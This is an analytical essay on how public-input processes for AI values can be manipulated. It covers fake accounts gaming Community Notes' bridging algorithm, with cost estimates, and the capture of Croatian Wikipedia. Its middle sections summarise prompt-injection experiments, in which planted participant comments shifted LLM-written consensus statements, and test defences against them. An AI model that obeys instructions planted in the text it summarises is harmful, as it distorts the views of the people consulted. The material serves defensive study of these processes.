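The software picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for a note's helpfulness score (i_n) and 0.03 for its position (f_n). The software therefore penalises a high helpfulness score five times as heavily as an equally extreme position. When shared politics could explain a note's support, it mostly attributes the support to politics.

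A simplified calculation with these weights shows the effect. Suppose every rater has average generosity and a known position of either +0.4 or −0.4.

| Ratings | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| 100 raters at +0.4, all "helpful" | 0.34 |
| 50 at +0.4 "helpful", 50 at −0.4 "not helpful" | 0.14 |
| 50 at +0.4 and 50 at −0.4, all "helpful" | 0.57 |
| 100 at +0.4 and 3 at −0.4, all "helpful" | 0.41 |

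Unanimous support from one side leaves the note below the 0.40 threshold, and a million more raters at +0.4 would not change that. Support from three raters on the other side is enough to reach it. This is reasonable if the three are sincere, since praise from an opponent is rare and informative. But an organised group with plenty of supporters then needs only a few people who can pass as opponents.

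### Accounts that pretend to disagree

The software learns a rater's position only from that rater's past ratings, so anyone can acquire a position by rating accordingly. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used simulations based on public data on 127 million ratings to measure how far a coordinated group could exploit this. The researchers came from Stanford University and X's Community Notes team.

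In the simulation, 100 centrally controlled accounts each rated 100 existing notes according to an assigned viewpoint. The software spread the accounts between about −0.4 and +0.4 on its viewpoint scale, as if they were people with a wide range of politics. If such accounts then all rate one note as helpful, the software counts this as agreement between opposed groups.

Selvam and colleagues next calculated how many extra ratings it would take to raise each recent note above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

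| Notes with a score below | Fake raters between −0.4 and +0.4 | Fake raters between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's line for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of below-median notes could be lifted this way. That assumes fake raters at more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. For the range they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, the attack worked best on notes that were already fairly close to passing, and it never lifted a note that raters had clearly rejected.

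The analysis also found that, oddly, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score under this equation. Suppose a note's raters all sit near −0.5 and like it, and someone at −1 then dislikes it. The software then estimates that support grows towards the right, and that people in the middle would like the note even more. This rarely matters in practice, but a participant whose vote against a principle helped it pass would have good reason to distrust the process.

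### What an attack costs, and what X added

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note as

C = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

where c_m is the cost of the software that predicts how notes will score, n_v is the number of ratings needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating, c_a is the cost of an account and c_v is the cost of casting one rating. The software costs next to nothing. An account needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month, and ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage costs about $0.05. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

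This estimate is probably too low for a first attack because it leaves out the 100 ratings that each simulated account cast to build its history, which would add $50 at the same wage. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, so a group without older accounts would have to plan ahead. Even so, the total is within the budget of any campaign.

The simulation covered only the core equation, not the several safeguards X has around it. One looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way, and can drop their ratings. Another recalculates scores without the 0.1% most active raters, and notes that then score too low must collect more ratings. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line, but accounts posing as opponents meet that condition automatically. The first two safeguards work best against a group that reuses its accounts on many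 notes.

The researchers' main remedy was to limit the attacker's choice of target. People can normally rate any note they like, so a bloc can converge on one. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X does not show the note. This raises n_a in the cost equation. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample, raising the cost from $30 to about $3,000.

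Selvam and colleagues give no measurements of how well the deployed check works. The check can stop a note from appearing but, as they describe it, does not restore a note that a bloc has voted down. Meta first built its own notes on X's published code. Its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. This score does not by itself prevent members of a group from posing as its opponents.

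### Voting notes down

The known cases of organised activity on Community Notes mostly involve removing notes, which fits a rule that lets either side block a note. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They gave low ratings to 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets from the Conservative Party, its candidates and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. An unusually high share of those notes lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. The five accounts may not have caused all of the removals, because notes on contested election claims may also lose support without coordinated rating. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts.

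Other campaigns recruited openly. In March 2025 a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note under one of its posts on X as unhelpful. The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, lost its status about a day later. According to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), researchers at Columbia University found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and one other.

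Accurate notes can also fail without a campaign against them. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for the conservative challenger. People and AI systems submitted over 50 notes correcting this, but none reached consensus. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta says this was not due to a shortage of ratings. A bridging rule treats a fact as a partisan opinion if enough people on one side reject it.

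These cases cannot show how large a hostile group has to be, because nobody knows the raters' real motives. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, giving each note a true level of helpfulness and copying the sparse pattern of real ratings on X. They then ran X's published code and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

Even when every rater was honest, the system usually left over 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of them unpublished. The tests differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that bridging works much better when every rater rates every note.

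The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes. When they targeted only notes that leaned one way, about 20% of raters could suppress all of those notes, and the other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

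To exclude bad raters, X's code removes anyone whose ratings match the eventual outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This worked well while bad raters were few. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they influenced the outcomes so much that their own ratings looked accurate, and the filter stopped catching them. Any process that scores participants by how often they agree with the result has this problem.

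A targeted campaign leaves a trace in publication rates. The rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the rate for other notes rose slightly. But noticing this requires knowing which way each note leans, and the software's estimates of that became unreliable under attack.

The number of raters these percentages represent also depends on the size of the pool. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be over 57,000 accounts. In a public-input process with 1,000 participants, 5% is 50 people. The simulation assumed that hostile raters were scattered at random among the notes. A group that concentrated on a few notes would need fewer raters.

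### What carries over to AI values

Any system that infers people's viewpoints from their votes, including Polis, has the weakness that Selvam and colleagues exploited. A bloc could split its members between the Polis groups by having them vote as each group usually does, and then have them all support the same principle. In a new conversation, members would have no earlier votes to learn from, but Polis normally shows participants a map of the groups as they form, so members could check whether they had landed in the right one. A convener could prevent that check by hiding the map until voting closes.

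Some of X's safeguards would work poorly for a crowd-sourced constitution. Accounts that act together are easiest to spot when they do so repeatedly, but a group that wants one principle in one constitution needs to act only once. On X, a note that appears wrongly also attracts new raters who may vote it down. A constitution has no such correction once the convener has closed the vote and the developer has trained the model.

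However, the check against solicited ratings would transfer well, because a convener can take weeks, while X wants notes to appear within hours. The convener could let anyone propose and vote on statements, then put the shortlist and the near misses to a fresh random sample. Software would assign the statements so that nobody could choose which ones to rate. To deal with vetoes, the check would have to restore statements that the open vote blocked but the sample supported, as well as remove those that passed only in the open vote. The sample would also need protection from fake participants, such as identity checks.

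Judging whether the final result was right would be harder. A fact-checker can compare a hidden note with the evidence, as DiResta did with the vote count in Los Angeles, but nobody can look up whether a chatbot ought to put liberty before welfare. A convener can therefore show that a small group blocked a principle, but not that the principle should have passed.

Bridging also does not limit who writes the proposals. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Someone with a good language model could likewise write much of a constitution by drafting statements that appeal to both groups, without anyone voting insincerely. Whether that is manipulation is debatable, since participants would have approved every line, but one person would have chosen the topics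 and wording.

Finally, a bloc may satisfy these rules without its members pretending to be opponents. Community Notes places raters along a single line, and Polis groups participants by the strongest divisions in their votes. An industry's employees and customers can be politically divided and still share an interest in how chatbots talk about its products. If 100 of them joined a consultation, they would support the industry's preferred principle from both groups, and the formula would count this as agreement between opponents. A convener could guard against this by defining the groups in advance around the interests at stake, such as companies and their users, but whoever drew up the list would then decide whose opposition counted.

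## When a language model writes the summary

Polis and Community Notes turn votes into results using published formulas that outsiders can rerun. Where people answer in their own words, many conveners now use a language model to merge the answers into one text. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of US rulemaking. No formula fixes how much weight the model gives each comment, so a group might change the text without changing any votes. The experiments on this problem used opinions about British public policy, or news reports, so applying their results to AI values is an inference.

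### How comments become a statement

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which looks for common ground in groups of up to five people. Each person writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts, and the software counts the predictions like ballots in a ranked-choice election. The group then ranks the leading drafts and criticises the winner, and the system revises it.

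A convener without engineers would probably use a simpler method, pasting all the comments below an instruction and asking one off-the-shelf model for a summary. The model then receives the instruction and the comments as one continuous text. Developers train models to favour the operator's instructions over quoted material, but the training is imperfect. If a participant writes an instruction to the model instead of an opinion, the model may follow it.

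Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that access controls cannot prevent prompt injection. A convener can keep outsiders from accessing the model's code and training data, but the process exists to collect text from the public.

### One planted comment among five

To measure the danger, Gudiño and colleagues took opinions that people in the UK had written for the Habermas Machine experiment in 2023. They replaced one opinion in each small group with a planted text, had a model write the consensus statement, and compared it with the one from the original opinions. A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous.

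*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), extended the test from three models to seven, developed by Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and two Swiss universities. The extended test covered 62 policy questions and 35,521 pairs of statements, all from cases where the original statement had matched the group's majority view. These were small, cheap models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current ones.

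Planted texts in favour of a policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into agreement. Texts against a policy turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive ones into disagreement. Every model was much easier to shift when the original statement was ambiguous. Statements tend to be ambiguous when a group is evenly divided, which is also when a convener is most likely to want help finding common ground.

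Direct orders to the model and texts telling it to report that agreement was impossible worked best. Emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements and made-up statistics worked less well. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the main weakness is the unclear boundary between the convener's instructions and the participants' content, rather than human-like openness to persuasion. But nearly all the emotional and statistical texts also told the model what its statement should say, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate persuasion from instruction, or show what an ordinary comment containing a false statistic would do.

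Gudiño and colleagues also found that statements on education, green policy and the regulation of consumption were easier to shift than those on institutions, infrastructure, public spending and tax. In nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when the result suited right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than when it suited left-wing parties that favour Scottish or Welsh independence or a united Ireland. The researchers used the parties' 2024 manifestos to determine which parties a result suited. The parties take positions on different questions, so the gap may come from the questions and not from any political leaning in the models.

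### Separating instructions from opinions

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to a small Meta model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. The table shows how often a planted text changed the statement's stance in any direction.

| Defence | Statements that changed stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspicious comments | 47.7% |
| The same, with each remaining comment reduced to a stance and short reasons | 41.6% |
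| The same, with the summariser trained to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The deletion step caught over 99% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the rate fell by only about 10 points. With the planted text gone, the model still got the group's view wrong nearly half the time. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are bad at the counting this task needs, and in the earlier study between 56% and 63% of statements failed to match the balance of opinion even without an attack. That is partly a matter of definition, since a hedged statement might fairly describe a group split three to two, but a good deal of the 57.9% probably reflects an unreliable summariser. Planted text clearly had an effect as well, because supportive and critical texts pushed ambiguous statements in opposite directions.

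Training the model to count made the largest difference. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the same job brought the rate down to 29.6%, which suggests that a convener should not rely on the summariser for the tally. Ordinary software can count the stances, and the model can then write a statement that must match the count.

The full defence changed the stance of about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything. If all these changes were errors, the defence would do more good than harm only when planted texts reached at least 28% of groups. In groups of five, roughly one participant in 15 would have to plant a text for that to happen. But some of the changes may have been corrections, because the undefended model was often wrong.

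Reducing each comment to a fixed format is the step that best separates instructions from data. In the experiment, a small classifier assigned each comment's stance and could output only "agree", "disagree" or "ambiguous", so a hostile comment could at worst be mislabelled at that point. The reasons are more vulnerable, because a language model has to write them and can repeat the hostile wording. It can also oversimplify what people meant or invent reasons they never gave. A convener could keep hostile wording out by dropping the reasons, but would be left with something close to an opinion poll.

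Gudiño-Rosero tested only injections that a person could read, and warns that attackers can study any published detector to find ways around it. The 99% figure therefore describes texts that were not written to evade that detector.

Summarising in small groups first would limit how far one comment can reach. Tessler and colleagues propose this for a different reason, that a summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check. They would split 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, merge the tables in clusters of ten, and then merge the clusters. One planted comment would then directly affect only one table. But 50 people with planted comments, scattered at random, would reach about 40% of the tables, so the method works less well against an organised group than against one person.

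### Floods and moderate voices

A bloc could also influence a summary with comments that contain no instructions, which an injection detector would not flag. It could send many versions of the same comment, or write comments that sound like a reasonable middle position. There seems to be no published test of either tactic on a model writing a consensus statement. The closest evidence on repetition comes from tests in which models judged factual claims.

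*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false news claims and recorded how often they accepted them.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

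Copies were more persuasive when they appeared to come from different outlets rather than one, except with Gemini Flash, which accepted nearly everything. For phi4 and Gemini Pro, varying the wording was the most effective method. A campaign that posts reworded comments under many names would give a summariser much the same kind of input.

Warning the model does not reliably fix this. Even with a note that the three copies came from one source, Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of the false claims, while Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced but did not remove their bias towards repeated claims. A convener who warned a summariser about a possible campaign might therefore see no effect, or might lose the views of everyone who happened to agree with the campaign.

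Repetition ought to count for something in a consultation. If 200 real people sincerely want the same rule, that shows more support than if one person does, whereas three copies of a news report are no better evidence than one. But a model reading 1,000 comments doesn't reliably count how many people hold each view, so "many participants felt" in its summary could describe 40 people or 400.

Copies can be merged before the model sees them, so that the model doesn't decide how much weight to give them, as *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) recommends for retrieved documents. Spangher and colleagues used software that measures overlapping wording to merge 10.8 million US public comments into 7.9 million clusters, the largest of which contained about 98,000 near-identical comments on national monuments. They acknowledge that deeper paraphrasing defeats the method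 and that it does not flag comments written by language models. Merging also counts 98,000 people as one, so a convener should publish the number of people behind each cluster alongside the summary.

A flood of comments from an organised group might do harm mainly by crowding out other views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 American opinions on tariffs, and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. If a bloc added several hundred comments, a concern previously common enough to appear in the summary might become a minority view and be left out. Nobody seems to have measured how many comments that would take.

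Moderate-sounding comments are harder to study because they may contain nothing false or hidden. A bloc that wants weak rules on advertising could write that chatbots should "balance transparency with a smooth experience". A summariser looking for common ground may well adopt the phrase, which sounds like a compromise but commits nobody to anything. The Habermas Machine has some protection because it predicts each person's ranking separately, so a bloc's comments count only towards its own members' rankings. Using rankings rather than scores also means a participant gains less by exaggerating. However, the system tended to give minority views too much weight once participants had written their criticisms. This helps sincere dissenters but would also reward a small bloc whose members all criticised the draft.

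### OpenAI's automated loop

The closest example in the development of a real value specification is OpenAI's use of its 2025 survey. OpenAI gave a reasoning model the cases where participants and the Model Spec Ranker disagreed, along with the participants' written explanations, and the model proposed changes to the Spec. The Ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'.

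Insincere rankings could help to create a gap between the public and the Spec, and if the same rankings were used to test proposals, they would also favour those that closed the gap. Drafting proposals from half of the participants' rankings and testing them against the other half's would help, although a bloc with members in both halves would keep its share of each.

The written explanations are the obvious place for an injection, because the reasoning model read them as free text. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations and also one conversation at a time. About 17 people responded to each prompt, so a planted explanation would be a noticeable part of the input for a single conversation, but could affect only the proposals from that conversation. In a large batch, it would be a tiny part of the input, but could interfere with how the model handled every subject in the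 batch. The two versions produced largely the same proposals in OpenAI's trial, so a proposal that appeared in only one would deserve a closer look.

Testing proposals against the rankings gives real protection, because an unpopular proposal would usually make the match worse. But the test covers only the prompts in the survey. Suppose a planted explanation led to a proposal that chatbots should criticise conspiracy theories more directly and should not question the safety of food additives. If no prompt mentioned additives, the second half would not affect the score and would be accepted with the first. OpenAI's researchers reworked the proposals by hand during an internal review, which would probably have caught anything so odd. Such a review becomes harder as the number of proposals grows.

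OpenAI also tried having a researcher write the proposals, with a reasoning model judging whether participants' explanations supported them, opposed them or did not address them. The researcher noticed that people valued attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. OpenAI expects this approach to work badly with many more participants. Under this approach, planted text can affect the drafting only if it persuades the researcher, but the judging model still reads it.

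OpenAI acknowledges that the loop's proposals can change depending on which model is used as the Ranker, and that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate because people find it harder to follow. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Checking the text before anyone adopts it

A convener can require the summary to link each sentence to the comments behind it. Readers can then see when a sentence has no supporting comments, or only one strange one, so the links work well against both invention and injection. They do little against a flood, which supplies hundreds of real comments to cite. The links also need checking, since a model usually produces them. They don't show which comments the summary ignored, so the convener should also publish a list of comments that no sentence cites.

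Running several models and comparing their summaries is cheap. Large differences are a useful warning, especially given OpenAI's finding about its interpreting model, but agreement is less reassuring because models can share the same faults. All seven models in Gudiño-Rosero's tests shared a weakness on divided questions, and most of those that Spangher and colleagues tested on proposed regulations sided with government most often and with labour unions least. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains more generally that extra AI agents reading the same source add information only up to a ceiling, which is lower when the agents make the same mistakes.

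Participants can also vote on the finished text. In the UK experiment they ranked the drafts and then chose between the original and revised statements, but Gudiño and colleagues tested only the drafting. A statement that ignored four people out of five to please one would probably have lost such a ranking. A vote by participants is therefore likely to be the best single defence against crude injections, and it works even when nobody knows how the text went wrong.

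A vote to endorse a summary can easily miss omissions. Suppose 12 people out of 100 raise a concern and the summary leaves it out. The other 88 have no reason to object, so the text could pass with 88% support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses critics who argue that endorsement is not enough and that people need to be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. Omissions are one reason they give. A convener could ask each participant whether the summary covers their main point, and look for groups who say no.

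Voting on the principles as a single list causes a similar problem. Most people who like 39 principles out of 40 will approve the whole list, so a bloc only needs to get its principle included. Voting on each principle separately removes that advantage but takes longer. The text can also change the opinions that the vote then confirms. Groups using the Habermas Machine ended up less divided than they began, although its developers found no sign that biased statements had moved people unfairly.

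A bloc can also vote on the final text, so a fresh random sample should vote alongside the people who wrote the comments, just as it should on a shortlist chosen by a bridging rule. The convener should also fix the number of redrafts in advance, because a model can produce new versions in seconds and, without a limit, one will eventually pass.

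## Control of the people who run the process

Fresh samples and limits on redrafting protect a result only if the convener applies them honestly. A group that controls the convener can choose the moderators, set the result aside or change the model afterwards, so it does not need to win votes. Nobody has documented such control in a public-input process for AI values. The closest evidence is the takeover of a Wikipedia edition, OpenAI's handling of its own survey, an insider's change to a chatbot's instructions in 2025, and a government's use of its buying power that year to favour certain values.

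### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has over 300 language editions, and the volunteers who write each one largely make their own rules and choose their own leaders. Administrators can delete pages and block people from editing. Bureaucrats can appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see technical data, such as IP addresses, which helps them detect when one person is using several accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, rarely gets involved in an edition's affairs.

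In a 2021 assessment, the Wikimedia Foundation found that a small group had in effect controlled the Croatian Wikipedia from 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Foundation's description of the members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs the takeover from 15 interviews with Wikipedia volunteers and staff. The edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could rise only through personal ties to the inner circle. Another later set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed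 on its positions before presenting them to everyone else. He also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom eventually fabricated account data. The group often used fake accounts to rig administrator elections, and by then it controlled the checkusers, whose job was to find such accounts.

Between 2017 and 2020, the edition described Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". It gave the low death tolls offered by Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' figures. Another passage claimed that Hitler had attacked Poland after the Poles committed genocide against Germans.

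The group mostly dealt with dissenters through what looked like routine moderation. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block people, and many editors left.

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newsletter, The Signpost, reports that editors had complained about the problem since about 2007 and newspapers had covered it since 2010. Several attempts to win back control failed. According to The Record, the Foundation got involved only after the group's leader was found to have used fake accounts to manipulate discussions and elections. A discussion among volunteers from across Wikipedia led to his ban in November 2020.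 Smallbones gives volunteers most of the credit, as do Kharazian and colleagues.

A decade of slanted articles had not been enough to remove the group, but fake accounts were a clear breach that outsiders could prove. A moderator who skewed a public-input process without faking anything might be harder to remove, since they would have a plausible reason for each statement they rejected.

### Standing communities and one-off samples

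The Serbian edition faced similar pressure from nationalists and had about as many readers, but avoided a takeover in those years. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this to early openness combined with formal rules. One of its founders made anybody who edited for a month an administrator, and let anybody who stayed for two months appoint administrators. This seems to have helped the edition build a larger and more varied body of editors, which one interviewee described as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also wrote down how to remove an administrator, and limited voting in administrator elections to accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits.

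The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two cases, and four of the interviewees were Serbian editors describing their own community. It has also looked weaker since 30 March 2026, when the Foundation banned at least six prominent Serbian editors from all its projects. Three were administrators, and two of those could appoint other administrators. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) notes that the Foundation published no reasons. Magazines in Belgrade had accused the edition of nationalist bias, but an experienced editor told The Signpost that the six did not seem to act as a group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The bans therefore don't establish a second capture, but they are a reason not to assume that good rules protect an edition permanently.

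A standing community is easier to take over when its electorate is small. From 2016 the Croatian edition averaged about 181 active editors a month, while about four million devices visited it. Suppose a community has 100 active members, 20 of whom belong to a bloc and always vote when it elects moderators. If a fifth of the other 80 vote, the bloc wins by 20 to 16. Suppose its moderators then make life unpleasant for critics, and a tenth of the remaining outsiders leave each year. After ten years about 28 outsiders are left, and they would need a turnout of over 70% to match the bloc, even though it has recruited nobody.

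If the convener draws a new sample for each consultation, a group that did well in one round gains no seats in the next. However, the staff, the survey company and the software usually stay the same between rounds, so they become the main target for anyone who wants lasting control.

No standing community currently writes an AI company's constitution. Anyone who sets one up, such as a permanent online forum that amends a list of principles, should expect to face the same problem as Croatian Wikipedia, particularly if the document governs a chatbot that millions of people use. Kharazian and colleagues found that a large audience made a Wikipedia edition a more attractive target for capture.

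### When the company has the last word

A company that asks for the public's views usually keeps the final decision. OpenAI, for example, internally reviewed the proposals from its 2025 survey.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched the company's earlier intentions but needed more work on safeguards |
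| Allow more political content tailored to individuals | Not adopted | It risked large-scale targeting of individuals |

Many participants had backed the second and third proposals. OpenAI explained that people had judged single answers without considering effects on society, such as whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate people on a mass scale. Its reviewers also considered product changes already under way and whether the model could reliably guess a user's intentions.

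The argument about mass manipulation is good, and it shows that a company's discretion can work as a defence. If a political consultancy had packed the survey to get a chatbot that writes personalised propaganda, the attempt would have failed at the review. But the same discretion would let the company turn down a popular proposal because it was bad for business. An outsider who sees only the decision and a sensible reason for it cannot tell whether the company was preventing manipulation or protecting its business.

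OpenAI also expects to adopt fewer changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The highest are hard rules that neither users nor business customers can override, mostly prohibitions on helping with serious harm or breaking the law. Lower ones include defaults, such as the chatbot's tone, which a user can change by asking. The public therefore has most influence over behaviour that users can already change themselves. Its limited influence over the highest rules is reassuring where they concern weapons, since no bloc should be able to vote those rules away. However, the company also decides each rule's level, so it could put a contested rule largely out of the public's reach by moving it up.

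Consultation may make a company's choices look more democratic than they are. Baum compares this to authoritarian rulers who hold sham elections to appear legitimate, and warns that unqualified enthusiasm for consulting society makes this kind of deception easier. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's survey was a sham. The company published the data, described what it had not adopted and admitted that it never asked participants about the final proposals. The more likely danger is that a company consults the public honestly, changes little, and then cites the consultation as proof that the public had its say.

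Several critics think AI companies have already reached that point. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's research arm showed in 2023 that democratic input works and that its product arm ignored the evidence. The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. It showed that a model trained on a list of principles drawn from the public can be about as capable as one trained on the company's own, but nobody had tried to manipulate the public list. A company that had promised to adopt that list automatically would have given a veto to anybody who could get a few committed people into the survey.

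*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the milder criticism that the big developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts AI alignment with lawmaking, which is at least meant to be transparent and open to participation, and treats the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises as rare exceptions.

A better way to judge a consultation is by what its participants could decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes collective control from alignment by who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. By that test, participants in OpenAI's survey had little control. Their views had some effect, but the company drafted and approved the changes.

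A convener can also overstate what participants agreed on. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association near Amsterdam that stopped using Polis after one experiment. The software had reported a consensus, but the association's leader saw no substantive connection between the statements in it. Connor argues that adding language models would produce "illusions of consensus", widely acceptable but generic statements that seem authoritative because they were computed. Her evidence is mostly interviews, lectures and press coverage, so it is a better guide to how the developers describe Polis than to how participants experience it. Still, generic statements suit a company that wants to keep its discretion. If the public's verdict is that a chatbot should be respectful, the company still decides whether respect means correcting a user's false belief or leaving it alone.

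No design can completely remove the convener's power. Baum observes that somebody has to decide whose views count and how to combine them before the public can decide anything, and that asking the public to settle those questions would be circular. He also warns that outsiders may try to influence the designers, for example by deceiving them, which would be much easier than persuading a country.

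### An unauthorised edit at xAI

A person with the right access can also bypass the designers. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions on X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI then announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model is given before it answers. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the person who made it had avoided the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person.

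The episode shows that one insider can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience within hours, without any training or votes. A constitution written by a perfectly representative public would not have prevented it. The episode is not evidence that the values the model learned in training changed, since the instruction was added on top of them and xAI could remove it.

The Grok case is also a poor guide to how often such things happen. People noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that only slanted its answers to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

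xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Two months later it made an authorised change, and the published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions in a separate piece of code, which had been active for 16 hours. Publishing the prompt had let outsiders read the new line, but it neither prevented the harm nor, on xAI's account, showed them the instructions that caused it. A published prompt is a reliable check only if it contains everything the model is reading.

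### A government as a customer

President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", of 23 July 2025, openly used the state's buying power by telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of the dogma that a neutral model must not favour. Contracts were to make suppliers pay for shutting a model down if the government ended the contract because the supplier had broken these terms. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying policies.

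The order shows that a government can use its spending to favour particular values without consulting the public or modifying a model. It applies only to what agencies buy, so developers can sell different models to other customers, though they might find it simpler to sell everyone the same one. The order alone does not show that any company changed its model's values.

Whether such pressure counts as capture depends partly on who ought to decide. Supporters can say that voters elected the president, which is a stronger mandate than any survey of 1,000 people, and that the government, like any customer, may choose what to buy. Critics can reply that public-input processes exist to avoid having the party in power define neutrality. The pressure would become capture, in the sense of lasting control, if developers kept rewriting their value specifications to suit whichever government was in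 office. A developer that had publicly committed to a consultation's result would at least have to explain such a rewrite.

### Checks on conveners

Publishing the votes and the code, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023, lets anyone recount the result. Hitzig and colleagues' CoVal data also lets outsiders see the criteria behind people's preferences. But a recount cannot show whether the convener chose the sample fairly, and it covers only the statements that moderators let through.

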